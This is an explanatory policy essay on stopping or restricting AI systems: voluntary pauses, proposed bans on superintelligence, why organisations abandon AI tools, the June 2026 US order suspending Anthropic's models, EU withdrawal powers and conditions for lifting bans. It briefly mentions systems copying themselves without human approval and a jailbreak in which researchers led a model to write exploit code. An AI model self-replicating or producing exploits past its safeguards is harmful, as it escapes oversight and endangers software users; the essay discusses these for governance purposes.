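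### Limits for every developer

A company that withholds a model gives up the revenue from it, while its competitors can sell something similar. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument is plausible, but every developer can use it, because each thinks it is one of the careful ones.

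The obvious remedy is a rule that applies to every company. In the earlier example, one company's withdrawal left the risk from terrorists close to 4%, but a rule that stopped all four companies would remove nearly all of it. Companies also wouldn't lose customers to each other by withdrawing.

The companies have moved some way towards this. In August the leading developers signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios observed in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. At a staff meeting in September, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would share. Siddiqui (2026), who reported this in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought agreement might be difficult.

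OpenAI later proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't yet specify where the first threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, the points on which rivals are most likely to disagree.

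An agreement among the largest companies to delay their products could also look like a cartel, and it may break competition law. The delay would favor whichever company was ahead, and the agreement wouldn't bind companies that hadn't signed, including foreign ones. Anthropic accepts that independent bodies should ultimately judge whether a developer's safety argument is good enough, and OpenAI supports international standards for when development should slow or stop. Both positions are easier to hold because no such body or standard exists yet.

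Others want governments to set the limits. More than 200 prominent people backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines when it began in September 2025. It called for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never use it for. Examples included systems that copy themselves without human approval and AI control of nuclear weapons. The deadline is now weeks away, and no agreement appears to be close.

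A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement demanding "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. The ban would be a moratorium, lasting until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building them. It covers development because a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone released it.

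Opponents object that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough for a law. Abilities also develop unevenly, so a model might surpass every mathematician and still fail at tasks an office worker finds easy. Lawmakers could use measurable stand-ins, such as the amount of computing used in training or scores on tests of automated research, but these would sometimes catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

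A ban would also delay medicines and other benefits that a superintelligent system might bring. That would be a serious loss if the system would have been safe, but the statement's supporters think nobody can currently show that it would be. Like the FDA, they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. However, the FDA can specify a trial that would satisfy it, and the statement has no comparable standard for what evidence should produce a scientific consensus. The ban could therefore last indefinitely even if the research went well.

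The hardest objection to an agreement to stop training frontier models is that a country might sign it and carry on in secret. AI developers are easier to watch than armies with autonomous drones, because training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and chips that only a few companies make. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they were used for. But as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, inspectors would have to watch smaller data centres too. Governments would therefore find the agreement easiest to enforce early, when the evidence of danger is most disputed.

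## Stopping a system in use and lifting a ban

An organisation may choose to give up an AI system that is already in use, or a government may order it off the market. Either way, the people who rely on the system lose it, and somebody may later have to decide whether it can return.

### Why organisations stop by themselves

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, reviewed the literature on why organisations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them. They sorted the reasons into six groups:

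- ethical concerns, such as discrimination or loss of privacy
- feedback from stakeholders, including protests by staff or the public
- problems in development, such as missing data or a model that performs badly
- organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities or too little support from leaders
- limits on money, time, computing or expertise
- legal and regulatory concerns

They then looked for real cases in a public database of AI incidents and found 91 abandoned systems, 85% of which were already in use when their owners abandoned them. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 decisions and limited resources to four. They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 projects that their organisations had dropped and five that they thought their organisations should have dropped. Problems in development were a factor in 14 of these 17 cases, limited resources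 in nine and ethical concerns in three.

The two sets of cases differ so much mainly because of where they come from. An incident database collects reported harms, so ethical concerns are bound to dominate it, and projects abandoned before launch rarely make the news. The survey has only seventeen cases, all from volunteers, so it can't show how common each reason is. But it is the better guide to what happens before launch, and it supports Chappidi and Singh's conclusion that projects often end for reasons other than ethics.

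They suggest that people worried about a harmful system point to what it will cost to maintain or to defend in court, since this may persuade managers more easily. That may well work, but a refusal based on cost ends once the cost is no longer a problem. Many respondents said their organisations would probably return to a project they had dropped, for example if they had "more time" or more staff.

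Public campaigns can also end a system. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had succeeded. They describe six stages, which can overlap or repeat:

1. Discovery: the public learns that the system exists or does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about it.
3. Dissemination: they publicise what they have found.
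4. Dialogue: the owner responds, often by denying the problem at first.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a legislature repairs the system, ends it or leaves it alone.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down and may compensate the people it harmed.

Owners chose to shut down most of the systems that ended, and publicity could prompt them to act quickly. Oregon's human services department had spent four years piloting software that screened reports of child abuse, but it decided to stop two weeks after the Associated Press published a critical story. Court cases took far longer. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut people's home care hours, and they waited three years for the state to abandon it. Care recipients in Idaho needed 2,000 hours of lawyers' time to win a settlement.

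Johnson and colleagues chose well-documented campaigns, so their 24 out of 40 isn't a general success rate. Publicity also depends on somebody noticing the problem. People who used a chatbot could post its bad advice online, but people whom an agency scored in secret often didn't know they had anything to complain about.

### What makes a "no" possible inside an organisation

Most of the people Chappidi and Singh surveyed reported no particular process for deciding whether to go ahead. One had warned a client that a tool for extracting information from leases would produce made-up details, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first" and the project continued. The warning had no effect because nobody had agreed beforehand how to respond to one.

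An organisation can prepare to stop a system in use by naming a person who may stop it, writing down when they must do so, and planning how to manage without it. For example, a council that uses software to set people's hours of home care might have staff reassess 200 random cases each month. Its rule might be that the director of social care must suspend the software if more than ten of those cases are wrong by over five hours a week. The director should be able to do this without the consent of the team that bought the software.

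Organisations probably neglect the exit plan more often than any other part. Johnson and colleagues report that when courts struck down software that allocated care, officials scrambled to find another way to allocate it. If the council makes 2,400 assessments a month and a trained assessor can do 80, it needs 30 assessors to replace the software. If it has kept only six, they can handle a fifth of the work. The council therefore has to decide in its plan whose cases come first and what everyone else gets in the meantime, such as their previous hours.

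Stopping the software doesn't undo its past decisions. Most owners in the 40 cases never followed up with the people their systems had wrongly turned down. The Dutch government was an exception and paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of benefit fraud. Suppliers can also sell a rejected system elsewhere. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using the crime prediction software PredPol, the company that made it renamed itself Geolitica.

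### The American order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners. Three days later it received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence to give either version to any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that a narrow weakness was no reason to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

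The government never published its reasons. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. An official gave a more specific reason in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), saying that another company claimed to have bypassed the model's safeguards. The official also said the administration had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. No public record shows which account is right.

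The other company was Amazon. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic ran the same test on other models, including much weaker ones, all of them could write that code.

Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, the government's AI testing centre tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing and research. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining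 controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed very little danger. The government gained some influence over future releases, but that has little to do with the bypass. This doesn't prove bad faith, since a report that looks alarming on a Friday can turn out to be minor after two weeks of testing. But someone should have compared Fable 5 with other models before the shutdown or within days of it.

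The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that customers use these models over the internet and never receive a copy. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department had not treated remote use of software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it went beyond the law.

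### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed the executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. He made the case at length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress.

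His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. It launched the model broadly after the administration gave its approval in July. OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight.

"Licensing" seems a fair description for the largest American developers, though the system lacks most of the features that make licensing tolerable. A drug company knows what it has to prove and gets a letter explaining any refusal. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for AI models, so it wasn't clear which models the framework covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes a similar complaint, that the June order wasn't based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

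Conner also warns that officials could secretly give one party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to make that power temporary and require disclosure and court review.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to tell the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable the copies that customers already have.

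The Commission can first evaluate the model, for example after its panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk. It can then negotiate with the provider and accept binding promises instead of ordering a withdrawal. The Act calls the order a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring it.

| | The US order of June 2026 | The EU's power over general-purpose models |
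|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 2018 export control law, which may not cover remote access | An article of the AI Act written for the purpose |
| Reasons | A private letter, which the press obtained | The Commission must give them to the provider, but has no clear duty to publish them |
| Chance to respond first | None required | Normally at least ten working days, except in urgent cases |
| Appeal | Congress excluded most ordinary court review, so a challenger has to argue that the order exceeded the law or broke the Constitution | The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision |
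| Speed | Immediate | Probably weeks or months, unless the case is urgent |

The EU's procedure is fairer, but the Commission doesn't appear to have used it yet, so nobody knows how quickly it could act in an emergency. If Amazon's technique had really let anyone attack a power grid, the Commission could have acted without waiting the ten working days and heard Anthropic afterwards. A government could limit the damage from mistaken emergency orders by making every such order lapse after, say, 14 days unless officials publish their reasons and a court can review them. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

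### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

Refusing to release a model disappoints potential users, but withdrawing one interrupts work that people have already built around it. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, yet more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. If the model had been on sale for a year, hospitals and banks might have depended on it, and switching it off in an evening could have done more harm than the flaw.

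Once people depend on an AI system, stopping it is more disruptive and less likely. This gives companies a reason to spread their products quickly, before anyone has assessed the risk. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring important users to keep a fallback, such as a second supplier, and by giving notice of a shutdown when the danger allows it.

A system is also hard to stop once other people have copies of it. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer that has published a model's weights cannot do this. If 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them obey an order to delete it, 1,000 people still have copies that they can pass on to anyone. An order can still make large websites remove the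 files and stop companies from building products on the model, which protects people much better from careless users than from determined ones.

### How to lift a ban

New Orleans loosened its face recognition ban after a rise in homicides, without testing whether the technology had become safer. There is very little guidance on how to make such decisions better. Chappidi and Singh recommend that organisations write down, and keep up to date, the conditions for returning to a system they have abandoned. Lawmakers could put such conditions in the text of a ban if evidence could resolve their objection, but this would not work for social scoring, because no trial could show that it is acceptable.

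A ban should state what result would justify lifting it, because "proof of safety" could mean almost anything. The provider should pay for the evidence, since it will profit from a good result, but an independent party should collect it. The ban also needs an exemption for trials, or the necessary research will be illegal. It should include a date when it will end or come up for renewal.

In an invented case, a state bans AI therapy for adults from 1 January 2027 because nobody has shown that it works as well as a human therapist or that it is safe for people in crisis. The law requires a separate trial for each question.

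The first trial compares a chatbot with human therapists in treating adults with moderate depression. The outcome is the patients' score after 12 weeks on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, with higher scores meaning worse depression. The chatbot passes if the trial shows, with the usual statistical confidence, that its patients score on average no more than 2 points worse than the therapists' patients.

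If patients' scores typically vary by about 6 points (the standard deviation), the number of patients needed in each group is about

2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × 6² ÷ 2² ≈ 190.

The calculation uses 1.96 so that a chatbot that is really 2 points worse than a therapist has at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and 1.28 so that one as good as a therapist has a 90% chance. If a fifth of the patients drop out, the trial needs about 240 in each group, or 480 altogether. A university runs the trial, registers the outcome measure in advance and gives the regulator the full data.

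Providers could fairly object that many people can't get a therapist, so a chatbot shouldn't have to match one. The law could allow for this by adding a group of patients on a waiting list to the trial. A chatbot that did worse than therapists but much better than waiting might then get conditional approval for people who face a long wait. Lawmakers should decide this before the trial, when nobody knows which companies the decision would help.

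A trial of 480 people is far too small to detect rare disasters, so the second trial measures only safety. It counts users whom the chatbot encourages to harm themselves, or fails to direct to human help when they are in danger. The limit is one such user in 1,000. By the rule of three, about 3,000 users with no failures would be enough, but a chatbot that fails only one user in 10,000 would still fail that trial 26% of the time. With 4,750 users and one failure allowed, that falls to about 8%, without making a chatbot at the 1-in-1,000 limit more likely to pass.

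Clinicians supervise the conversations and can intervene, but a failure counts even if they intervene. The trial stops at the second failure, because the chatbot can no longer pass. The provider has to pay in advance for human therapy for everyone enrolled, so that patients aren't left without therapy if the trial stops.

If each user has 20 conversations, there are 95,000 to read. At six an hour, that is roughly a year's work for nine people, which a serious company can afford. The regulator should also plant some failures in the transcripts to check that the readers notice them.

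Providers must publish every attempt at the safety trial, because a chatbot exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. A company that tried 14 times would have about an even chance of passing at least once. Permission covers only the version tested, and after a major change to the underlying model, the provider must repeat at least the safety trial.

Once a provider submits complete results, the regulator has 90 days to decide. If the regulator misses the deadline, the provider may offer the chatbot under the conditions of the safety trial, so officials can't keep the ban going by ignoring an application. If no provider has applied by 31 December 2031, the ban ends unless the legislature votes to renew it.

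Companies could wait for the ban to expire, although a rival that passed the trials sooner would have the market to itself until then. The ban might also end with the evidence no better than when it began. That risk seems tolerable for AI therapy, because adults can already discuss their problems with general chatbots and the legislature can still vote to renew the ban. But a ban on a system that might cause a catastrophe should by default stay in force until somebody supplies the evidence.
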